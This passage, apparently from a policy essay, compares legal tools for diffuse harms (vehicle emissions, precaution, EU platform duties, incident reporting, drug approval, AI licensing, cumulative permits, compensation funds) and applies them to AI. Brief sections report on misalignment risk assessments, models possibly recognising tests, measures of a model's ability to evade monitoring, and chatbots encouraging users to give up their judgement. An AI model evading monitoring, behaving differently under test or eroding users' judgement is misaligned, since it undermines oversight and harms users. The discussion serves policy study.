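In 1977 Congress wrote the approach taken in *Ethyl* into the Clean Air Act. EPA can regulate emissions from new vehicles if they "cause, or contribute to" pollution that it can reasonably expect to endanger public health or welfare. After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency had to decide whether greenhouse gases met this test. In 2009 it found that they did, although the American vehicles it considered produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This decision, the endangerment finding, became the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gas emissions from those vehicles.

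EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles to address global climate change, and also that such regulation would be futile.

The futility argument resembles a strict but-for test. If a regulator could act only when its own rule would make a noticeable difference, it could never regulate one small source among many. Judge Wright rejected this reasoning for lead, but EPA was regulating the source of 90% of the lead in the air. The argument is stronger when 96% of emissions come from elsewhere. A national AI regulator could face the same argument, because people can download open-weight models from other countries.

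A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in March, but the case has moved slowly and was still pending on 19 November. An order in April set deadlines for motions but none for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of the finding. In July, many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, objecting in their motion that EPA based its final futility argument on data and methods it had not previously disclosed (quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Environmental and public health groups have also sued over the repeal procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

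Late disclosure had also helped defeat the asbestos ban. An agency therefore has to justify removing a rule much as it would justify adopting one. The administration has continued to repeal climate rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the latest step as preparing for EPA to stop regulating climate entirely, if the courts allow it. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggests that pending litigation may be delaying another major step.

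Even when a regulator has the power to act on a risk, the protection may not last, because a new government can weigh the same risk differently. This is a particular problem for harms that take decades to build up.

### Precaution in European law

The EU treaties make the precautionary principle a basis for environmental policy. The principle, which European courts also apply to public health, allows officials to act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established the risk. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people.

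In 1998 the EU's Council, which represents national governments, banned the use of the antibiotic virginiamycin as a growth promoter. The EU's scientific committee had advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had arisen. The feared harm was diffuse because many farms contributed a little, resistance would build up slowly, and a hospital patient could not have traced an infection to one farm.

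The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the Council did not have to wait until the harm occurred or the science was certain. But the Council could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and it needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. If it departed from its scientific committee's opinion, it had to give reasons based on evidence of at least the same scientific quality as that opinion. This is close to the American court's position in *Ethyl*. A fear that AI will one day erode human influence might be too hypothetical to support a rule, but several good studies showing that officials rarely overrule an AI system's advice could be enough.

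Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution carries risks too. Strict tests for medicines keep out dangerous drugs but delay useful ones, and a country that closes nuclear plants may burn more coal. If a regulator must avoid every option that might cause serious harm, it can neither act nor refrain from acting. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid new dangers more than familiar ones. He would keep a narrower form of precaution for potential catastrophes.

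Sunstein's objection defeats the strongest version of the precautionary principle, but EU courts do not apply that version. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2000 require officials to consider the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and to review measures as the science develops. His objection still matters when officials weigh those costs and benefits. A limit on AI health advice might prevent some people from acting on wrong answers while leaving others with no advice at all, and both groups would be hard to count.

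### What companies must assess in the EU

EU law also makes large companies look for harms themselves. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, without proving that it injured anyone.

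In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. That fine did not concern systemic risk, but an earlier case did. In 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing, as the act requires, whether it might be addictive. Within four months of the Commission opening a case, TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU.

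In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations might harm users, especially children. The New Mexico judge had to decide whether Meta's features had harmed the state's teenagers, whereas the Commission could begin with gaps in TikTok's own assessment. But a company that writes its own assessment can play down the risks, and the Commission then has to show why the assessment is inadequate.

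The EU's AI Act places similar duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples, but each company makes the initial judgement about which ones its model poses.

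| Diffuse harm | Must every signatory assess it? | Closest item in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate manipulation of large groups | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| Careless errors that pollute information | Only if the company identifies the risk | False content |
| Small effects on many users' mental health | Only if the company identifies the risk | Public mental health |
| Crowding out | Only if the company identifies the risk | Economic security |
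| Gradual disempowerment | Only if the company identifies the risk | Democratic processes, concentration of power |

In the code, loss of control refers to people becoming unable to direct or shut down a model. This does not seem to cover gradual disempowerment, since a ministry that always follows a model's advice could still switch it off.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk leaves another gap because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much of the crowding out and epistemic pollution may come from cheap models that are good enough to write product reviews. A company could then argue that these harms are not specific to the capabilities of its most advanced model.

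### Counting incidents one at a time

Regulators also learn about harms from incident reports, so the way a law defines an incident affects which harms they notice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested reporting rules on ten real incidents. They found that the rules work well for sudden, severe events but tend to miss harms that accumulate.

| Law | How it counts | Examples of thresholds |
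|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | A single incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| EU AI Act | One incident at a time | Serious harm to a person's health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| EU rules on computer failures in finance | Related incidents with the same root cause together | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, or losses above €100,000 |

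Suppose the same fault in a chatbot seriously injures one person a week. After a year it has injured 52 people, but each incident is far below SB 53's threshold. Under a rule like the one for banks, the company would have to add the injuries together.

One of the paper's real examples is Grok, the chatbot on X, which users at the peak used to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, a rate of more than 160,000 a day. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together would score 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions strictly, the images scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm, even as a group. The scale had no way to combine distress, loss of dignity and other harms, so adding up incidents solves only part of the problem.

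For their other main example, psychological harm, they cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's original post used that percentage only for possible signs of psychosis or mania and gave a separate 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because some people would have had them anyway.

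Gomez and colleagues call diffuse AI harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear beginning or end. Companies required to report whenever such a harm existed would be reporting all the time, but they would never have to report one if the rule covered only distinct events. Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud, which is to expect some losses and raise the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report any abnormal rise.

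For example, if 7 in every 10,000 users normally show signs of a crisis each week, a company with 100 million users would expect 70,000 such cases a week. With a 10% tolerance, the company would have to report when the count reached 77,000. The regulator would then know when to start investigating, without needing to know what had caused any one person's crisis.

If the company reset its baseline every year, the rate could rise by 9% a year, more than doubling in ten years, without triggering a report. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but the company would still need to allow for changes in who uses the product. The method would also miss harm already present when measurement began, because it detects only changes from the baseline.

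Developers hold most of the data but, Gomez and colleagues argue, have the least incentive to report it. Some have published useful figures voluntarily. Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as encouraging a user to give up their own judgement, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A one-off study cannot replace continuous monitoring, and other companies may define the same harm differently.

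### Proving an imminent catastrophe in court

A legislature could also require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. That standard would be much higher than the one in *Ethyl*, where EPA needed to find only a significant risk and could issue the rule itself, leaving the companies to challenge it.

The imminence requirement would exclude almost every diffuse harm. Suppose a model's effects on public information would become catastrophic after 20 years of use. In the first year, the government could not show that the catastrophe was imminent. By the time it could, most of the damage might already have happened, and people might depend on the model too much to give it up. EPA would probably have lost the *Ethyl* case under this test, because lead poisoning from petrol built up gradually.

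There are good reasons to require strong proof before blocking a model completely. A mistaken ban could deprive millions of people of a useful product, and an official could use the power to ban models to punish a company for its politics. The judges in the asbestos case demanded more evidence for a ban than for a milder rule. A court hearing also gives the company a chance to answer the evidence.

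Those reasons are much weaker for measures such as monitoring, warnings or independent tests. If regulators could still order such measures on weaker evidence, a high threshold for bans would matter less for diffuse harms. The threshold would matter more if the same national law overrode state laws, because that could remove milder rules that states had already adopted.

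## Requiring developers to show safety before release

In most of the cases so far, a product stayed on sale until a government or an injured person could prove it did harm. A law can reverse this by requiring pre-market approval. The producer then has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and can't sell the product until it has shown that the product is safe enough.

### Drugs since 1962

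American drug law came to require proof of safety before sale in two steps. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Congress responded by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept asking the company for better data. Since 1962 companies have needed the FDA's express approval to sell a new drug and have had to prove that it is both safe and effective.

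A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, and to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for an effect. Finally, it compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment in trials with hundreds or thousands more patients. The FDA must refuse approval if the results do not show that the drug is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

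The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 of them, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. Without the new burden of proof, manufacturers would have had little reason to test them.

Requiring proof of safety before release delays useful products. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962 and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the number had started falling earlier. Better evidence comes from 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000. This suggests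 that reviews had been too slow, but not that companies should be able to skip them, because companies still had the burden of proof after the fees were introduced.

An approval process can also miss a harm that consists of extra cases of a common disease. Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed FDA review in 1999 and stayed on sale for five years. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated with colleagues in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors might have noticed the harm sooner if the drug had caused a rare illness instead of heart attacks, which are common.

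Some companies avoid the burden of showing safety by selling a product under a different legal category. Sellers of dietary supplements do not need FDA approval, and since 1994 the agency has had to prove that a supplement is dangerous before banning it. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a weight-loss stimulant, until 2004, after linking it to 155 deaths. An AI company could similarly describe a chatbot as a companion instead of a treatment for depression.

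Makers of medical devices can often skip new trials by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one hip implant, which failed in many patients, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. AI developers release new versions far more often than device makers do. If each version only had to match the last, a model could soon be very different from any that had been properly tested.

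### Pesticides and chemicals

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give EPA studies of its effects on people and wildlife. EPA weighs the risks against the benefits and registers the product only if the harm is not unreasonable. The company still has the burden of proof if EPA later tries to cancel the registration.

Safety review before release relies on studies supplied by companies, and this is its weak point. Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory that did more than a third of America's toxicology testing, turned out in the 1970s to have faked results, and a jury convicted three of its former managers in 1983. Regulators responded by setting standards for laboratory records and inspecting laboratories. EPA can also register a pesticide before the company has finished every study. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that EPA could not reliably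 track whether the missing studies had arrived.

The EU extended the approach to ordinary industrial chemicals in 2007 with a regulation known as REACH. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

Registration shifts only the burden of production. The agency checks that a file is complete but does not certify that the substance is safe. For some of the most dangerous substances, REACH also shifts the burden of persuasion. A company must stop using them unless it proves that it can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

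Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, which has produced a great deal of information that nobody previously had to collect. The agency has found important data missing from most of the files it examined closely, but it tends to pick files where it expects gaps. The companies usually kept selling their substances while they supplied the missing data.

The one-tonne threshold applies to each company separately. If 50 importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of the same substance, Europe receives 45 tonnes and none of the importers has to register it.

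### Licences for AI

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar burden for high-risk AI. A regulator would set thresholds for acceptable risk, and a developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below them. The evidence could include tests of a model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings, records of its training, and proof of good security and emergency plans. The proposal draws on fields such as nuclear safety and mainly addresses threats to global security. A regulator could apply the same method to slower harms, but would first have to decide how much damage to public information or human influence is acceptable.

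Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) cover more of those slower harms in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. They argue that enforcement after harm has occurred has left many people without a remedy, and that a developer should have to justify a high-risk system before using it. The developer would have to prove that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose is legitimate.

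Requiring accuracy could reduce the careless errors that pollute public information. Fairness and legitimacy are much harder to test, so an official who refused a licence on those grounds would be making a largely political judgement. Malgieri and Pasquale see the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at this kind of licensing and want to strengthen it. Under the act, most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

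The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but stated that it did not require licensing. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

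A developer under this system can't easily tell what it has to prove, whereas a drug company knows in advance which questions its trials must answer. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still keeping the details of the framework secret in early November.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies jointly accept a burden of proof. The companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a way to preserve individual freedom and human control, which is close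 to the concern about gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI did suggest a measure and published its own scores.

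Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw problems with using loss as a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models.

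| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a company can change a model's loss by adjusting how it trains or tests the model, and that a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

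These measures are reasonable for deciding when a model might escape human control, but they are poor measures of diffuse harm because that harm depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do.

### Whether anyone can prove safety

Opponents of these rules object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, because it can answer an unlimited number of questions and people keep finding new uses for it. If they are right, requiring developers to prove safety before release would in effect ban general-purpose models.

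Drug regulators avoid the valid objection to requiring absolute safety by defining a particular risk, setting a limit and stating how confident they need to be. In 2008, after a study linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to measure the risk to the heart. Before approval, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a larger trial after approval. One such trial found in 2015 that empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38%. The FDA withdrew the fixed limits in 2020, after the trials found no increase in heart attacks.

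The developer of Maria's chatbot could run a similar test. Suppose it gave the chatbot to 19,000 people at random, kept it from another 19,000, and later found depression in 5.65% of the first group and 5% of the second. The relative risk would be 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.04 to 1.23. This would be good evidence of harm. But the interval lies entirely below 1.3, so the chatbot would pass and could then cause 650,000 extra cases among 100 million users. The limit has to be lower when more people are exposed. A limit of 1.05 would keep this chatbot off the market, but the maker of a harmless chatbot would then need about 250,000 participants for an 80% chance of passing.

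Models also change much faster than drugs. A regulator could not run a new trial for every update, though it could approve some updates in advance. The FDA already does this for medical devices that use AI, if the maker explains what it plans to change and how it will test the result.

A trial also misses harms that depend on how many other people use the product, such as crowding out. Nobody has a test for gradual disempowerment, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose. Requiring developers to disprove the harm would therefore ban every release. Whether that ban is justified depends on how bad it is to block a safe model compared with releasing a harmful one, the same comparison that sets the decision threshold. A regulator could avoid both a ban and an unrestricted release by approving the model in one region and measuring the effects before deciding whether to allow more.

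### One developer and one kind of risk

Even when a developer has good access to the evidence, the burden can be hard to meet. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. The argument takes more than sixty pages and rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

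METR, the research group that ran the trial with programmers, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

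A regulator that asked whether the models were more likely than not to be safe might therefore have approved them, while one that required confident proof would have refused. The approval would also soon be out of date, because limited ability gives less reassurance with each new model. The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing.

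Reviews of another risk, AI that speeds up AI research, show similar problems. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily check such judgments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors.

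Some of the best evidence also becomes available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

Anthropic could at least study these risks in its own models and offices. Most of the evidence about epistemic pollution or crowding out lies outside any one company, and the August report does not cover those harms.

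A company that voluntarily accepts a burden of proof can also drop it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current safety policy abandons its promise to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company needed the flexibility.

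### Ball's voluntary certificates

Dean Ball, who favours dividing AI risks by contract, has also proposed a voluntary certification scheme for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify that a developer takes more care than the law normally requires. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, while developers that stayed out would face ordinary lawsuits. Several private bodies could compete, each with its own standards and methods.

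Ball worries that a single government regulator would become a target for lobbyists. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could ask it to protect them from AI, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's work. Government agencies are also often short of money and slow to adopt new technology. Ball would certify companies rather than individual models, partly because earlier rules based on a model's size missed models that gained their abilities through reinforcement learning, a fault Kaplan also found in using loss as the measure.

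His concern about lobbying applies especially to crowding out. Many American states require a company to prove that an area needs a new hospital before building one, and existing hospitals can object. If an AI regulator made developers prove they would not take anyone's work, every threatened profession would have the same power to object.

The scheme does less for people who suffer diffuse harm. Ball designed it mainly for physical injury and property loss. The protection covers misuse, but much diffuse harm comes from ordinary use. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

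Still, Ball also wants to encourage developers to give the government and the public information about how people use models, so that economists can study the effects on jobs. A certificate that required such data would help more with crowding out than another safety test. Ball has since joined the industry, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

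### When every product passes and the total does harm

When regulators approve products one at a time, each product can be acceptable while all of them together do serious harm. American air pollution law addresses this problem. Since 1977, a company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area that meets national air standards has had to show, to get a permit before building, that its emissions will not cause or contribute to pollution above the legal limits.

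The company usually starts with a computer model of how its emissions will spread. If the predicted effect is large enough to matter, the company adds it to the existing pollution and compares the total with the limit. This process does not require the company to prove that its own smoke is harmless or the government to connect anyone's asthma with the factory.

Suppose the limit is 100 units, the background level is 92, and two factories each want to add 5.

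| How the regulator judges each application | First factory | Second factory | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its emissions alone | 5, approved | 5, approved | 102 |
| Its emissions plus the original background | 97, approved | 97, approved | 102 |
| Its emissions plus everything already approved | 97, approved | 102, refused | 97 |

Only the last method keeps the air within the limit. The second factory could still get a permit by cutting its emissions to 3, or by paying an existing factory to cut 2. In areas already over the limit, American law generally requires a large new source to secure reductions elsewhere larger than its own emissions.

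The two factories are equally dirty, so refusing the one that applied second may seem unfair. The government could instead give each 4 units or auction the remaining 8. With AI, a first-come, first-served rule would favour today's largest companies, whose products are already part of the background.

Another weakness is that permit authorities often treat a very small contribution as zero. If they ignored anything below 1 unit, 20 workshops adding half a unit each would raise the level from 92 to 102 without any of them failing the test. In a 2013 case, EPA accepted that a source below the agency's own cut-off could still push an area over the limit.

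Congress applied a similar idea to food in 1996, when it required EPA to consider a person's total exposure to a pesticide from food, water and household use, together with other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Officials call the acceptable total a "risk cup". A company that wants approval for a new use may have to give up an old one to stay within that total. The law is a useful precedent for AI because it groups products by the harm they do, regardless of who makes them.

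### What limit AI would need

To issue permits like these for AI, a regulator would need a unit of harm, a measurement of the existing level, a limit on the total and a way to predict how much each new product would add. Wrong answers to health questions are a fairly easy case. Suppose a country limits them to 10 million a day and audits find that existing products give 9.2 million. A developer expects its new chatbot to answer 50 million health questions a day with a 1% error rate, adding 500,000 wrong answers for a total of 9.7 million. A second chatbot of the same kind would bring the total to 10.2 million, so its developer would have to reduce the error rate to 0.6% or limit how many questions the chatbot answers.

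But the regulator would also have to consider where people would otherwise have asked their questions. If 80% of the first chatbot's questions would have gone to existing products with a 2% error rate, it would prevent 800,000 wrong answers and give 500,000 of its own, so the total would fall by 300,000. A regulator that ignored this could refuse a product that makes the information people get more reliable. The regulator would also need to count dangerous errors separately, since a wrong dose of insulin matters more than a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin.

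Effects on mental health would be harder to add up. Developers could run trials, and a regulator could set a limit on the total extra cases of depression from all chatbots. However, many people use several chatbots, so the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the effects measured in separate trials.

Crowding out can be roughly measured in lost commissions or earnings, but there is no obvious limit to set on it because, unlike smoke, it comes with a benefit to the public in the form of cheaper pictures. A legislature would have to decide how much of a trade to preserve, if any.

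To guard against gradual disempowerment, a government could start with its own decisions. It might measure the share of benefit claims that software decides without an official having time to review them, and require any department buying a new system to show that the overall share would stay below 20%. That would protect human influence over benefits, but not over companies or culture, where nobody has agreed on how to measure it.

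Permits also depend on the regulator being able to monitor the source. A regulator can require the operator of an online chatbot to report how many questions the chatbot answers and how often it is wrong, but the regulator would have no such figures for private copies of open-weight models.

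## Funds and levies that pay without proof of individual cause

A permit system can limit future harm, but it pays nothing to people already hurt. To compensate them, some legislatures have collected money from a whole industry and paid everyone who meets a few conditions, without requiring proof of what caused each person's loss.

Maria's case shows why such a fund is attractive. Suppose each of the 650,000 extra cases of depression does $10,000 of damage. A levy of $65 on each of the chatbot's 100 million users would raise $6.5 billion, which would cover all the damage. If the fund split that equally among all 5.65 million depressed users, each would get about $1,150. Maria would get much less than her loss, but she wouldn't have to sue.

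Existing schemes have different ways of deciding who pays and who qualifies.

| Scheme | Who pays | What a claimant must show | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine injury programme | Vaccine makers, who pass the tax on in their prices | A listed injury soon after a listed vaccine | Special masters at a federal court | $5.7 billion since 1988 |
| Japan's 1973 air pollution scheme | Factories that emit sulphur, and vehicle owners | A lung disease and time spent in a polluted district | The regional governor, after hearing an expert board | Around ¥100 billion a year in the 1980s |
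| Superfund, for polluted land in the US | Companies connected with the site | Hazardous waste at the site and the company's connection to it | EPA and federal judges | About $1.2 billion a year of public money, plus what companies spend |
| New York's climate law | Large fossil fuel producers | No individual claims; the state calculates each company's share | The state's environmental agency | Meant to raise $75 billion, but blocked |

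### A tax on every vaccine dose

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 so that families could claim from a public fund instead. The fund is financed by a tax on vaccines of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs the programme. A combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed at $2.25.

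The programme's table lists injuries and how soon each must appear. For example, a severe allergic reaction must appear within four hours. If an injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves that something else probably did. People with other injuries can still claim, but they must prove causation by the usual civil standard. Neither group has to prove that a manufacturer was careless.

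HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows 13,310 successful vaccine injury claims and 13,360 dismissals by August 2026. Claimants had received about $5 billion and lawyers $650 million, including fees for many claims that failed. A claim takes two to three years on average. In about 60% of awards, the government settled without concluding that the vaccine had caused the injury, so the number of awards does not reliably indicate how often vaccines cause harm.

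In return, the manufacturers got protection from lawsuits. People must apply to the programme before suing, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. A chatbot fund with similar terms would be a bad deal for a heavy user with strong evidence of what caused her illness, especially if it also limited payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, as the programme does.

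### Lung disease in polluted districts

In 1972, people with lung disease won a lawsuit against companies whose factories had polluted the air in Yokkaichi, a Japanese industrial city. Many others were suing or preparing to sue, and in 1973 parliament passed the *Act on Compensation for Pollution-related Health Damage*. Under the Act, once an expert board has confirmed a person's diagnosis, a governor certifies that air pollution caused the disease.

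*Longitudinal study of respiratory function and symptoms in a non-smoking group* describes how the scheme worked in Kurashiki. To be certified, a person needed a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis, asthma or emphysema and had to have spent time in a designated area. Neither requirement excluded smokers, and *Tobacco use among designated air pollution victims* later examined how smoking affected the lungs of people the city had certified. The scheme therefore probably paid for some illness that cigarettes had caused. By 1988 Kurashiki had certified 3,838 people, 0.9% of its population.

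Factories paid according to how much sulphur they emitted, and a vehicle tax covered part of the cost. Because the scheme had to raise enough to pay the patients' costs, the charge per unit of sulphur rose steeply as emissions fell. The charge gave factories a good reason to cut sulphur but no reason to cut other pollutants.

Japan stopped certifying new air pollution patients in 1988. Sulphur levels had fallen and industry groups had campaigned for the change, but traffic exhaust was still a problem. People continued to sue, and residents of Amagasaki won in a lower court in 2000.

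The same law was much stricter about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning from contaminated fish. Its criteria show that a fund can drop proof of causation and still exclude most victims by defining the disease narrowly. *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution* explains that the criteria adopted in 1977 required loss of sensation in all four limbs and at least one more severe symptom, such as a narrowed field of vision. Officials certified fewer than 3,000 people around the Shiranui Sea, where perhaps 500,000 had been exposed. In 2013 Japan's Supreme Court recognised a victim who had only the sensory symptoms. *Reevaluating Role of Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020) argues that lawsuits have had to make up for the scheme's failings.

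### Superfund and the 9% railways

Superfund, a 1980 American law, pays for cleaning up land, but not for treating people who fell ill. According to Karwacki and Mayland's *Superfund Climate Acts Under Threat*, the companies that must pay are past and present owners of a polluted site and those that produced, treated, transported or disposed of the waste. They are liable even if they were not careless, and each is normally liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves that there is a reasonable way to separate its share.

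The Supreme Court considered how precise that proof must be in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had spilled pesticides for years and then gone out of business. Two railway companies had leased it part of the site. The trial judge estimated their share from three figures: their land was 19% of the site, the lease covered 45% of the time the distributor had operated, and about two-thirds of the pollution requiring clean-up involved chemicals spilled on their land. The judge multiplied these to get about 6%, raised the result by half in case the estimate was too low, and made the railways pay 9%.

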